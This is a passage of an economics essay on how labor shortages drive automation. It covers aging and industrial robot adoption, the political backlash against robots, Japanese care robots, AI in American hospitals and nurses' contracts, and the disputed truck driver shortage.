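AT&T's exchanges and California's tomato fields are single cases whose peculiarities could explain what happened. Industrial robots allow a broader test, because dozens of countries bought them in the same years while their populations aged at different speeds. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts a machine as an industrial robot if it works without an operator and can switch between jobs such as welding, assembly and packaging. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots for every thousand industrial workers, Japan had 13.8, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that aging explains much of this difference, and their study is the strongest broad evidence for induced automation.

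### Why aging makes factory workers scarce

People tend to leave manual factory work as they get older. In the United States, the ratio of blue-collar workers to white-collar and service workers drops steeply from about age 50 or 55. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore treat production work as the job of people aged 21 to 55, whom they call middle-aged. When a large generation passes 55 and a smaller one follows it, factories have fewer people to choose from, production workers' wages should rise, and a robot that was too expensive before may become worth buying.

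The measure of aging is the change from 1990 to 2025 in the number of people aged 56 and over per hundred people aged 21 to 55. A country that goes from 30 to 60 has aged by 30 percentage points. Germany aged by about 51 points and the United States by 28. The figures for the later years are United Nations forecasts from 2015.

A robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that buys one has to think about whom it will be able to hire a decade later. Aging up to 2015 and the further aging expected by 2025 predicted robot purchases through 2014 equally well, while aging between 1950 and 1990 did not predict them. Firms seem to have bought robots partly because they expected shortages, so automation can arrive before any jobs go unfilled.

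### Sixty countries compared

Acemoglu and Restrepo had usable robot counts for 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. They left out Japan because the IFR changed its definition of a Japanese robot in 2000. In the average country, robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.63 to 3.47. The figure rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the half of the countries that aged faster, and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half.

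Countries that age quickly also tend to be richer and better educated, so the economists controlled for income, population, schooling, region and initial age structure. A country that aged by 10 points more than another added about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers over the period, compared with an average increase of about 3. Aging alone accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption across countries. If the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between them would have been about half as large, or about a fifth as large when the calculation gives more weight to countries with big manufacturing sectors.

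Automation could also cause aging. If factories automate and stop hiring, fewer young immigrants come and more young people leave, which makes the population older. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo used past birthrates as an instrumental variable. Someone born in 1960 was 30 in 1990 and reached 65 by 2025, so birthrates from 1950 to 1984 largely determine a country's age structure in the robot era, and parents in those years were not responding to robot prices decades later. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used only the part of aging that past birthrates predict, the estimated effect of aging on robot adoption was slightly larger than their original estimate.

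The method assumes that past birthrates affect robot adoption only through the age of the population. This could be wrong if countries with few births in the 1960s differ from others in some lasting way, such as their institutions, that also favors robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore split the period at 2005 and compared each country with itself. Countries generally added robots faster in the half when they aged faster, though these estimates are less precise.

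The evidence from inside the United States is weaker. Local robot counts weren't available, so the economists looked for integrators, the firms that install and program robots, in 722 local labor markets. With the birthrate method, an area that aged by 10 points more was 6.45 percentage points more likely to have an integrator, compared with an average likelihood of 20 percent. Without that method, the difference was only about 1.5 points and hard to distinguish from chance. Americans move between areas far more than people move between countries, which is a good reason to prefer the birthrate figure, but the result then depends heavily on the method.

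This evidence links robot adoption to a scarcity of workers of particular ages rather than of workers in general. Once Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for aging, neither total population growth nor the share of people over 65 made any difference to adoption. This suggests that a country whose workforce shrank evenly at every age would not automate any faster. They had no data on vacancies, so they could not observe shortages in the strict sense. They did find that manufacturing wages rose relative to other wages where the population aged faster, and in American local markets the rise was larger for blue-collar workers. So employers were probably paying more for scarce workers, as standard economic theory predicts, rather than leaving jobs empty at unchanged pay.

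### Where the effect is strongest

Aging should have little effect on robot purchases in an industry that employs mostly older people, because a shortage of younger workers barely affects it. It should also have little effect where robots cannot do the work, however expensive workers become. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested both predictions using data on robot purchases in 19 industries.

In chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, an industry that depends heavily on workers under 56, a 10-point increase in aging raised purchases by about 0.25 robots per thousand workers a year. In textiles, which depends on them much less, it raised purchases by 0.05. The economists also used an index of the share of working hours that Americans spent on tasks robots could do. The same increase in aging raised purchases by about 0.2 more robots per thousand workers a year in metal products, which score near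 the top of the index, than in agriculture, which scores near the bottom.

Tomatoes and asparagus showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Labor scarcity also seems to have helped produce better machines. A difference in aging as large as the one between Germany and the United States is associated with a 24 percent higher share of robot-related patents and roughly double the share of robots in exports of industrial goods.

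Robots made industry more productive, but workers received a smaller share of the income. Between 1995 and 2007, 10 points more aging was associated with a rise of about 16 percent in output per worker in the industries best suited to robots, relative to those least suited. In countries that aged faster, labor's share of income fell in industry generally and tended to fall most in the industries where robots were most useful. Even if robots never lower wages, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, most of the gains can still go to the owners.

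### What this implies for AI

Aging had the same effect on several other kinds of factory automation, including numerically controlled machines, automatic welders and looms. It had no effect on manual machine tools, which need an operator, or on laundry and vending machines. If older societies automated because customers wanted more automated services, they should have bought more vending machines too.

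Aging countries did not import more computers or take out a larger share of patents on software. This makes it harder to use the robot study to predict where AI will go first, because AI is software and much of what it does is office work. How much harder depends on whether AI acts more like a computer or more like a robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo regard computers as machines that often help people do their existing jobs, and by Acemoglu's reasoning about labor-saving technology, a labor shortage need not encourage tools of that kind. If AI takes tasks away from people as a robot does, a shortage should encourage it, but only a shortage of the people whose tasks AI can do.

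An aging population does not obviously create a shortage of office workers. In the model, older people do the service and support work, so aging makes office workers more plentiful relative to factory workers. The paper uses this crude division to keep the mathematics simple, but if it holds, an aging country has a reason to automate welding before bookkeeping. The model also leaves out work that an older population needs more of, such as nursing, where the scarcity comes from rising demand. The paper noted in 2021 that AI could automate a broader set of tasks and that there was little research on automating work outside production.

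Industrial robots also differ from AI in price. A robot costs roughly $50,000 to $120,000 and works in one place, so each factory has to compare that cost with its own labor costs. A robot that costs $22 an hour saves money in a town where the same work costs $24 by hand but not where it costs $20, so labor scarcity decides which town automates. An AI program that costs $1 an hour saves money in both. Where AI is very cheap relative to labor, the places and occupations it reaches first should depend much more on what it can do than on how hard it is to hire workers.

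### Robots and votes

In the United States, each additional robot in a local labor market reduced employment there by about six workers, according to an earlier estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo cited in *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019). Wages also fell, mainly in the lower half of the pay scale. In the aging study, Acemoglu and Restrepo broke the losses down by age for 1990 to 2007. People aged 35 to 54 lost the most in both jobs and pay, those just over 55 lost a little, and those over 65 lost nothing.

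Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked in *Political machinery* whether robots also changed votes. For each area, they multiplied the share of local jobs in each industry by the national increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry between 2011 and 2015, and added up the results. An area full of car plants therefore has a higher exposure to robots than an area full of offices. They then looked at how much the Republican share of the two-party vote rose from Mitt Romney in 2012 to Donald Trump in 2016 in 3,108 counties.

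The Republican share rose more in exposed counties. Before any adjustments, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure swung to Trump by 1.3 points more than one at the 25th, a sizable difference given the average swing of 5.9 points. But exposed counties also had fewer graduates and more unemployment. When the economists adjusted for those differences, Chinese imports and each county's state, the gap shrank to about 0.4 points. It was about 0.9 points when they used each area's industries in 1980 as an instrumental variable, to avoid picking up recent local troubles. They also tried an instrument based on robot adoption in Europe, but it was too weak in the most demanding comparison to be informative.

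Frey and his colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, if the growth in robot exposure had been 95 percent lower. This result is fragile. They used the 0.9-point estimate of the effect, and even then Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point. With the 0.4-point estimate, the same calculation gives her only Michigan, and Trump still wins the presidency. Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes, so many other factors could also have changed the outcome there.

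It is also hard to say how far these were votes against robots. Frey and colleagues note that Trump barely mentioned technology, though he promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs long since lost to machines. Voters in these counties may have been angry about their prospects without blaming machines.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied western Europe, first in the 2019 paper, which covers 14 countries. They used the same kind of regional exposure measure, with robot adoption in other countries as the instrument, and found that nationalist and radical-right parties did better in districts where exposure was higher. They then analyzed the votes that about 100,000 people reported to the European Social Survey.

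To measure individual exposure to robots, the study used employment data from the early 1990s to estimate which occupations someone of a given age, sex, education and region would probably have had before the robots came. It weighted each occupation by how easily machines could do it, and multiplied the total by the country's pace of robot adoption. A measure based on current jobs would have classed a car worker who lost a job to a robot and became a janitor as safe. The study's measure also counts a young man as exposed if he would once have gone into the car plant but never got the chance.

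Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) reported in the published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, that people more exposed to robot adoption were more likely to vote for the radical right, even after controlling for nativism, traditional values, fear of losing status and exposure to globalization. According to Bocconi University, where the three worked, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than people at the 25th, a large difference given that the radical right averaged only about 5 percent support in the sample. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

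Left-wing parties did not gain from exposure to robots, and mainstream left parties may have lost votes, although people in occupations at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution. Weaker unions are one possible reason. Agnolin (2025), in *Essays on the Material Origins of Political Change*, found with Anelli, Colantone and Stanig that union membership fell further in the western European regions most exposed to robots, mainly because jobs moved from unionized industries into services with few members. Fewer disputes over robots in a region may therefore reflect a lack of union members to start them rather than consent.

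These results tell us little about graduates, whose work AI can increasingly do. According to *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* (2025), earlier researchers mostly regarded the higher educated as gaining from new technology and voting for mainstream parties.

### Who paid in Germany

Germany had twice as many robots per industrial worker as the United States and was aging much faster, so it is a good place to test whether robots can fill labor shortages without hurting workers. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used administrative records to compare German local labor markets that were more and less exposed to robots. The more exposed markets lost manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs fully made up for the losses.

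People already working in the factories mostly did well. Their employment became more stable because many of them took over new tasks in the same plant, and by several measures the new jobs were better. However, in an earlier paper, *German Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found that these workers kept their jobs but accepted lower wages. The losses fell mainly on machine operators with medium skills, while managers gained.

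The burden fell mostly on young people starting work, who found fewer factory jobs open to them. Many turned from vocational training to colleges and universities, according to the University of Konstanz's *Featured Publication* notice on the 2021 paper.

This is nearly the reverse of what happened at AT&T, where the women already working as operators did worst and later generations found other work. One possible reason is that a German plant that bought welding robots still made cars and could move its welders to other tasks, while a telephone exchange had little other work to offer its operators.

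Germany thus fits the shortage argument better than any other case so far, at least for workers who already had jobs. But a factory that installs robots can also stop offering apprenticeships without dismissing anyone, and the teenagers who would have applied may not know that robots were involved.

### Whether scarcity softened the backlash

Acemoglu told MIT News, his university's press office, that using robots to fill labor gaps was "a potential explanation" for why Germany, Japan and South Korea had avoided labor market outcomes as bad as America's. He was talking about jobs and pay, and the evidence does not yet show that voters in those countries minded robots less.

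Germany differs from the United States in more than its age structure. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with more union bargaining, stronger employment protection and higher labor taxes also adopted more robots, presumably because these make labor expensive. Unions and employment protection also make it harder to dismiss people, so German factory workers may have kept their jobs because of these protections rather than because there was nobody to replace them.

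The voting studies also don't settle whether labor shortages reduce opposition to automation, because neither measure of exposure separates robots bought to fill a shortage of workers from robots bought to save on wages. Comparing the two results doesn't help, since one is 0.9 points of the two-party vote in American counties and the other is 3.5 points of radical-right support among European individuals. But the backlash occurred in western Europe, where several countries were aging quickly, and this counts against the strongest form of the claim that shortages reduce opposition. Part of the reason could be that European voters include people who never got factory jobs, and a shortage does not protect them.

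Robots may also have eased a labor shortage in one country and harmed workers in another, as can happen in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of several countries. Germany and Japan made more than 80 percent of the roughly 381,000 robots installed worldwide in 2017. American voters may have been reacting indirectly to a shortage of welders in Germany.

None of these studies directly tested whether the same exposure to robots moved fewer votes in places where people of working age were becoming scarce. Anelli and colleagues looked at how the effect of robots varied with nativism, status anxiety, traditional values and globalization, but not with labor scarcity. They compared people or regions within the same country at the same election, so their results would not show whether Germans in general minded robots less than Italians. The test could still be done with much the same data, by checking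 whether the gap in voting between more and less exposed people was smaller in the countries, or better still the regions, that were aging fastest.

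## Nursing and elder care, 2010 to 2026

Aging reduces the number of workers available to factories and nursing homes alike, but it also gives nursing homes more residents. If labor shortages bring automation early, elder care in Japan should therefore show it. People aged 65 and over made up 29.3 percent of Japan's population in 2024, and the government has subsidized care robots since 2013. American hospitals are a second case, because their managers also say they cannot find enough nurses, and some now give computer programs work that nurses used to do.

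### How short of staff care is

Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a set of slides on care technology policy, it needs 250,000 more than that by fiscal 2026 and 570,000 more by fiscal 2040. The ministry adds up the number of workers that Japan's 47 prefectures expect to need for their planned services. The figures therefore measure expected need rather than vacancies, and they would fall if governments planned fewer nursing-home places, even if no one were hired.

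Employer reports come closer to measuring a labor shortage in the strict sense. *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) surveyed organizations that run Japan's special nursing homes, where people who need constant care usually stay for the rest of their lives. It found that 64 percent of the homes were short of staff, down 5 percentage points from a year earlier, but the average gap had grown by 1.9 people to 5.5. Care also has about twice as many vacancies per applicant as the Japanese average, according to *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026).

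Low pay is one reason Japan is short of care workers. Eggleston and colleagues put the average hourly wage of care workers at 965 yen in 2017, only 7 percent above the average minimum wage. Lower back pain is another reason, cited by 14.3 percent of those who quit care jobs. Nursing homes cannot raise prices to fund higher wages because the government sets the same prices for every home.

In the United States, people disagree about whether nurses are scarce. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration projected in 2024 that the country would have about 6 percent fewer registered nurses in 2037 than it would need to keep care at its current level. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, argues that the country has enough nurses but too few jobs they are willing to stay in. It points out that about a million more people hold active nursing licenses than work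 as registered nurses. Some of these people have retired, teach, or manage hospitals, so the number who might return is smaller.

Hospitals may have posts they cannot fill, and the union may also be right that lighter workloads would fill them. The two sides disagree about the remedy. If the union is right, a machine that does the work of missing nurses also lets the hospital keep the conditions that drove them away.

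### What Japan paid for

Japan's health and industry ministries began subsidizing the development of care robots in April 2013. From 2015, the national government also gave the prefectures money they could use to help nursing homes buy the robots. Eggleston and colleagues report that a typical subsidy in 2017 covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered these subsidies.

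The terms are now much more generous. In fiscal 2026 the cap is 1 million yen for a lifting or bathing machine and 300,000 yen for most other devices, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, and a home that meets certain conditions, including making its staffing more efficient, gets back at least three-quarters of what it spends. Even so, the government's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 set aside far more for raising care workers' wages and improving workplaces (192 billion yen) than for technology and helping small providers cooperate (22 billion yen).

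"Robot" has a broad meaning here. Lifting devices include powered suits that carers wear and machines that take some of the weight when a resident moves from bed to wheelchair. Monitoring devices are mostly sensors, such as bed pads that alert staff when someone gets up. Others help residents walk or bathe, predict when they will need the toilet, or keep them company. The government also subsidizes record-keeping software and headsets, which few people would call robots.

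In government trials, these devices saved minutes of work but did not replace whole jobs. Monitoring sensors saved each night worker an average of 17 minutes across 38 homes. Record-keeping software saved six minutes per worker per shift across nine homes. A lifting device that let one carer do the work of two saved nine minutes each time a resident needed help with the toilet. At six minutes per shift, the record-keeping software would save one eight-hour shift of work for every 80 worked. The government wants to cut working time in care by 20 percent by 2040.

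### Which machines the homes kept

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's latest national survey, *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), covers the devices care providers had in late 2025. About a third of the providers contacted replied. The first column below covers 2,565 residential homes. The other two cover surveyed providers of all kinds that had bought the device.

| Device | Residential homes that have it | Owners that no longer use it | Average price |
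|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping software | 56.4% | 0.3% | 4.65 million yen for the whole home |
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 1.8% | 254,000 yen |
| Bathing | 26.2% | 2.7% | 3.32 million yen |
| Lifting | 15.8% | 18.7% | 570,000 yen |
| Mobility | 4.4% | 11.8% | 518,000 yen |
| Communication | 2.9% | 18.8% | 394,000 yen |
| Toileting | 2.2% | 12.8% | 418,000 yen |

Only 10.2 percent of homes had record-keeping software in fiscal 2022, and 30 percent had monitoring devices. So adoption has been fast recently, but mainly of software and sensors. Eggleston and colleagues had expected homes to automate physically demanding tasks such as lifting among the first, because these tasks wear out a scarce workforce. In their 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, over 85 percent agreed that lifting robots eased the physical strain on staff, but five years later fewer than one in six homes had any.

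The difference seems to lie in how well the machine does the work, since price does not explain it. A lifting device costs about twice as much as a monitoring device. But bathing equipment costs about six times as much as a lifting device, and it is more common and almost all its owners still use it.

The anthropologist James Wright observed a nursing home's trial of three robots and concluded in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) that they took up time staff would otherwise have spent with residents. Staff gave up on the lifting machine within days because it was awkward and slow to wheel between rooms, and only a few residents could use it comfortably. A robot seal called Paro soothed some residents, but one became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it, so staff had to monitor both her and the robot. Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercise sessions, but a care worker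 had to stand beside it, repeating its words and copying its movements. Staff also had to charge, clean and store the machines.

One home is not enough to show how common this was, but the survey figures are consistent with what Wright saw. Nearly a fifth of owners had stopped using their lifting or communication devices, while hardly any had stopped using sensors or software. A sensor pad stays in the bed and requires little work until the resident moves.

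### Whether the shortage decided who automated

Japan adopted care robots earlier and more widely than most countries, which fits the industrial evidence from aging countries. Shortages explain much less of the difference in adoption between homes within Japan. In 2017, 26 percent of the 857 homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied had some kind of robot. Robots were more common in larger homes and in homes that had other equipment such as wheelchair scales, employed a human resources manager, or had raised wages to keep staff. Raising wages may indicate trouble hiring. But homes were not clearly more likely to have a robot in localities where other managers complained of too few care workers, or in prefectures with more care vacancies per applicant.

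Subsidies had a clearer effect on robot adoption. If a prefecture planned to subsidize one more robot per nursing home, a home there was about 43 percentage points more likely to have a robot. The prefectures with the tightest labor markets were no quicker than others to offer subsidies.

A more recent case involves the care plans that care managers and care providers used to send each other by fax, by post or by hand. By May 2025, 5.3 percent had joined a government system that replaces the paper, and after the government waived the fee, the share reached 10.2 percent in December. The government then made membership a condition for some of its funding for higher wages. By the end of May 2026, 45.1 percent had joined, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. The shortage of care workers probably changed little in those five months, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

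Homes have also eased shortages by hiring workers from countries such as Vietnam and Indonesia, who, unlike machines, can do the whole job. Of the special nursing homes that 溝川 surveyed, 65.1 percent employed foreign workers, several times the share of residential homes with a lifting machine.

### What robots did to care jobs

Homes that buy robots differ from other homes in many ways, so Eggleston and colleagues used prefectures' plans to subsidize robots as an instrumental variable, assuming the plans affected staffing only by making robots more common. They estimated that a robot raised the number of care workers in a home by 28 percent and the number of nurses by 39 percent. Managers of homes with robots were also about 26 percentage points less likely to say they had trouble keeping staff. On average, about a third of managers reported this problem.

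These are very large effects for machines that save a few minutes a shift, and the method helps explain their size. The average home was in a prefecture that planned 0.21 subsidized robots per home, which raised the share of homes with a robot by about 9 percentage points (0.21 × 0.43). To estimate a robot's effect, the method essentially divides the difference in staffing between prefectures by the difference in the share of homes with a robot. A 28 percent effect therefore comes from a difference of roughly 2.5 percent in the number of care workers, multiplied by about eleven (1 ÷ 0.09). If prefectures with generous subsidies had slightly better-staffed homes for some other reason, the method would multiply that difference by eleven too.

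The economists tested for this and found that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labor markets. But the estimate for care workers was close to zero until the economists also adjusted for how much help residents needed. Results also differed between versions of the study. An abstract posted by HAI, Stanford's AI institute, reported little effect on overall staffing or wages, and higher turnover among regular care workers. The published result may well be right about the direction of the effect, but the 28 percent figure deserves little weight.

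All the extra workers in the published study were non-regular, with temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled from an average of 12, while the number of regular ones fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. Revenue did not grow. Custodial homes were already 97 percent full and could not raise prices, so it is hard to see how they could have paid for 28 percent more care. Most likely, many of the new workers worked short hours. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours and acknowledge that the total amount of work may not have changed.

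If sensors make nights less stressful, a home may still be able to ease a shortage by hiring people who would never take a full-time job with night shifts. The benefit to regular staff is less clear. In the 2021 version, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly wages, which they took as a sign of a lighter workload. Some nurses may welcome working fewer nights, but others may need the lost pay.

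In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, the same three economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed individual homes using surveys from 2020 and 2022 that recorded which tasks the robots did. Homes that adopted robots employed more people and kept them longer, especially non-regular care workers in homes with monitoring devices. Staff spent more of their time on personal contact with residents, and the homes used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers. The study cannot rule out that homes already improving were more likely to buy robots. However, there were more falls in homes with robots that help residents move about.

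Unlike in telephone exchanges, machines have not removed most of the work in care homes. Only 3.3 percent of homes that use monitoring devices have cut the number of staff on duty at night, according to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, although 40 percent now visit residents according to their condition rather than on fixed rounds. The government also lets some homes employ 0.9 care workers or nurses for every three residents instead of one, if three months of data show that care has not suffered and staff have less to do. The ministry's reports for fiscal 2024 included only eight such homes.

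Care workers in Japan have therefore had little reason to oppose care technology. Among providers without it, 68 percent cited cost as a reason and 8 percent cited reluctance to use it. Managers probably filled in the survey, so it may understate staff reluctance. The government's 2015 robot strategy also aimed to raise the share of people who want robots used in care from 60 to 80 percent.

### Which nursing tasks AI can do

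Nursing combines physical work with a lot of record-keeping and phone calls. AI can do little of the physical work, such as turning patients in bed, washing them, inserting drips or helping them walk to the bathroom. It can draft notes, monitor vital signs for early warnings, handle routine calls and assemble the evidence that insurers require before they pay.

American hospitals have quickly adopted AI for some of this work. The federal office responsible for health information technology found that 71 percent of hospitals used AI to make predictions from patient records in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Among those hospitals, the two fastest-growing uses were billing, which rose from 36 to 61 percent, and scheduling, which rose from 51 to 67 percent. When hospitals speak of a nursing shortage, though, they usually mean a lack of nurses on the wards, not a lack of billing staff.

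AI that does paperwork could still help on the wards, because nurses spend part of every shift on records. How much it helps depends on whether the hospital lets nurses use the saved time for their patients or assigns them more patients. Unions ask for fixed staffing levels partly to prevent the latter.

Telephone work is closer to replacement. Hippocratic AI, an American start-up, sells programs that call patients before operations and after they go home. In 2024 the company advertised them at about $9 an hour and presented them as a response to the health worker shortage. At that price the program is cheaper than a nurse even in a fully staffed hospital, so a nursing shortage would mainly serve to justify the purchase.

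Unions also worry about nurses who are still learning. Joe-Ann Fergus, the executive director of the Massachusetts Nurses Association, told Prism (2026) that newer clinicians are already at risk of losing skills where hospitals have brought AI into triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. That would hurt these clinicians and might also make experienced nurses scarcer later.

### The New York contracts and the Montefiore layoffs

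On January 12, 2026, nearly 15,000 nurses at three New York City hospital systems, NewYork-Presbyterian, Mount Sinai and Montefiore, began the largest nurses' strike in the city's history. They wanted higher pay, enforceable staffing levels and better security against violence. According to The Lamp, an Australian nurses' magazine, they also wanted their rights protected as hospitals used more AI in clinical work. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), belongs to National Nurses United.

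About 10,500 nurses at Mount Sinai and Montefiore approved new contracts on February 11, Fortune (2026) reported. Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian did not approve a contract until February 21, when 93 percent voted in favor. The nurses got additional staff and raises of more than 12 percent over three years. All the contracts included safeguards on AI, for the first time according to NYSNA. NewYork-Presbyterian nurses also won stronger protection against layoffs, according to West Side Spirit's *NY-Presbyterian Nurses Ratify Contract Ending Bitter Strike* (2026).

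A shortage may have helped the nurses win this. People who could easily find another job risk less by striking, and hospitals that struggle to hire have more reason to settle. So a shortage can strengthen opposition to a machine while also giving employers an argument for buying it.

The first test of the AI language came within months, at Montefiore in the Bronx. Twelve nurses there worked in utilization review, reading patients' charts and making the case to insurers for covering the treatment that doctors order. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, who had been at the hospital for 39 years, told Prism that after the strike the group had to start using software from Datavant, which describes its product as an AI platform. The nurses assumed it was there to clear the backlog from the strike, but managers told them to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal. On May 6 a union representative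 told them that Montefiore planned to eliminate all twelve positions, and they lost their jobs in early July.

In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a member of the union's committee at Montefiore said the layoffs violated the contract won in the strike. The nurses wanted the hospital to cancel the layoffs and talk to them about the work. They would accept AI as an aid if a licensed nurse still did the final review. Montefiore denied replacing anyone with Datavant and called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading". A spokesperson told Prism that the software was a nonclinical paperwork tool but did not say whether it used AI.

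Whether Montefiore broke the contract depends on wording that the two sides read differently. City council member Shirley Aldebol said that complying with the contract meant "engaging in meaningful discussion" of plans for technology that could replace nurses. If the contract requires only discussion, the hospital would have to talk to the nurses first but could still go ahead. Calling the tool nonclinical may also matter, because a rule about AI in patient care might not cover a program that handles insurance forms.

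If Shuler's account is right, the strike itself created the shortage that led to the software's adoption, and the software stayed when the nurses came back. The tomato growers of the 1960s similarly kept their harvesters after pickers became easier to find. The twelve did office work that software can do, while the nursing jobs that hospitals say they cannot fill are mostly physical ones on the wards. A hospital short of nurses could in principle offer the twelve those jobs, but a nurse who moved to a desk after decades on the wards may not be able to go back to lifting patients.

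### How each side uses the shortage

Nurses' unions generally respond to the shortage argument that hospitals created the vacancies by giving each nurse too many patients, and that the remedy is to hire and keep more nurses. The New York contracts reflect this position by both restricting AI and setting staffing levels the union can enforce. National Nurses United has drawn up an AI bill of rights for nurses and patients. LaborPress' *Twelve Laid Off NYSNA-Represented Nurses At Montefiore Hospital In The Bronx* reports that the union is pressing for limits on AI in contracts and in law, and describes the Montefiore case as one of the first AI-related layoffs the union has dealt with.

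Hospitals and vendors mostly avoid saying that AI replaces nurses. Montefiore said it invests in technology to get the best care for its patients. Hippocratic AI says its programs do not diagnose and only take on low-risk tasks that staff have no time for. It is easier to believe that AI does work staff have no time for when it makes follow-up calls that no one was making than when it reviews claims that twelve nurses were already reviewing. Japan's sensors also mostly do work that staff were not doing, because they monitor residents between rounds, when no staff were in the room.

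Some states have also restricted how AI products can be presented. A 2025 Oregon law bars anything other than a human from using "nurse," "registered nurse," or similar titles. A California law passed the same year prohibits AI products from suggesting that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Both took effect on January 1, 2026. They protect patients from mistaking a program for a nurse and give nurses some control over the name of their profession. Neither law limits the tasks that hospitals can give to software, and nobody at Montefiore had called the Datavant program a nurse.

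## Trucking, 2015 to 2026

American trucking companies have complained of a driver shortage since the 1980s, and the makers of driverless trucks now present them as a solution. Hospitals and nurses' unions argue mostly about why jobs are unfilled, but in trucking, economists also dispute whether a lasting shortage exists, and they have tested the claim in several ways.

### How the trade association counts missing drivers

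The best-known estimates of the driver shortage come from American Trucking Associations (ATA), a federation of state trade groups that lobbies for trucking companies. ATA estimated that the industry was 60,800 drivers short in 2018 and might be 160,000 short in 2028 (Cullen 2019, *ATA: Truck Driver Shortage Threatens Supply Chain*). Its 2021 estimate was a record, at just over 80,000 (Cullen 2021, *ATA: Truck Driver Shortage Hits Record High of 80,000*). Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, put the 2022 figure at about 78,000. An older forecast, in FreightWaves' *ATA's Costello projects out the driver shortage, and it's a big number*, predicted a shortage of 175,000 by 2026 if nothing changed.

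ATA calculates each current shortage figure by subtracting the number of drivers in the market from the "optimal" number for the amount of freight. It does not publish the full method, but Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023), in *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?*, found a detailed description of how the forecasts work in a 2005 study that ATA commissioned from the consultants Global Insight. The consultants worked out what share of each age, sex and ethnic group drove trucks, and applied those shares to population forecasts to estimate the future supply of drivers. They then compared that supply with the number of drivers the freight would need, according to an economic forecast.

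This method is weak because it leaves out changes in pay, as an example with invented figures shows. In the example, carriers employ 300,000 long-haul drivers. Freight growth raises the number they want by 2 percent a year, while the population forecast implies only 0.5 percent more drivers a year. After ten years, carriers want about 366,000 drivers and have about 315,000, so the forecast is a shortage of roughly 50,000. But if every 1 percent rise in drivers' pay, relative to other jobs, attracted 2 percent more drivers, a raise of about 8 percent spread over the ten years would close the gap.

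Global Insight forecast a shortage of 111,000 drivers for 2014 "in the absence of substantial market adjustments", and said that pay would have to rise. Trucking companies complained of a shortage that year, but they also raised pay, and more people came in from groups that had supplied few drivers before. By 2016 the market was sluggish. Burks and colleagues calculate that between the low point after the 2008 recession and early 2016, real hourly pay in long-distance general freight rose by 11 percent and the number of workers by almost 16 percent. Some of those workers would have come anyway as the economy recovered, but the market did make the adjustment that the forecast had left out.

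### Testing the claim

Burks and Monaco (2018), in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?*, compared truck drivers with other manual workers from 2003 to 2017. They found some of the usual signs of a tight market. Drivers' pay was strong for manual work, their numbers held up, and their unemployment rate stayed below that of other manual workers. But people also entered and left truck driving in response to relative pay, much as economists would expect. They concluded that the market worked about as well as any other manual labor market, and that higher pay should end a shortage, given time.

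Monaco worked at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which published a shorter version of the study in March 2019. Bob Costello, chief economist of the American Trucking Associations (ATA), replied the same month in *ATA Statement on Flaws in Bureau of Labor Statistics' Driver Shortage Article* (2019). He objected that the shortage was mainly in long-haul truckload, the business of carrying full trailers long distances for any paying customer, and that the study could not tell those drivers from others. The criticism was fair. Burks and Monaco had themselves noted that the industry's complaints came from this segment, which employs between a sixth and a quarter of heavy-truck drivers, and that their data could not isolate it.

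Costello also wrote that carriers had plenty of applicants but too few who qualified. Some had to reject 90 percent of them, for reasons such as a bad driving record or a failed drug test. A lack of qualified applicants at the going pay is still a shortage by the definition used here. But a carrier that offered more could attract drivers with clean records from other employers, and Costello has said that the companies with the least trouble generally pay more and get drivers home more often. Finally, he argued that rising pay was a sign of trouble, though it is also how a shortage ends.

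In 2023, Burks and colleagues examined pay in long-haul trucking and found no sign of a lasting labor shortage. Hourly pay in home building, the usual comparison, has been higher than in long-haul trucking since about 2000, although the gap almost closed for a short period in 2011 and 2012. The pay data are imperfect because they include office staff.

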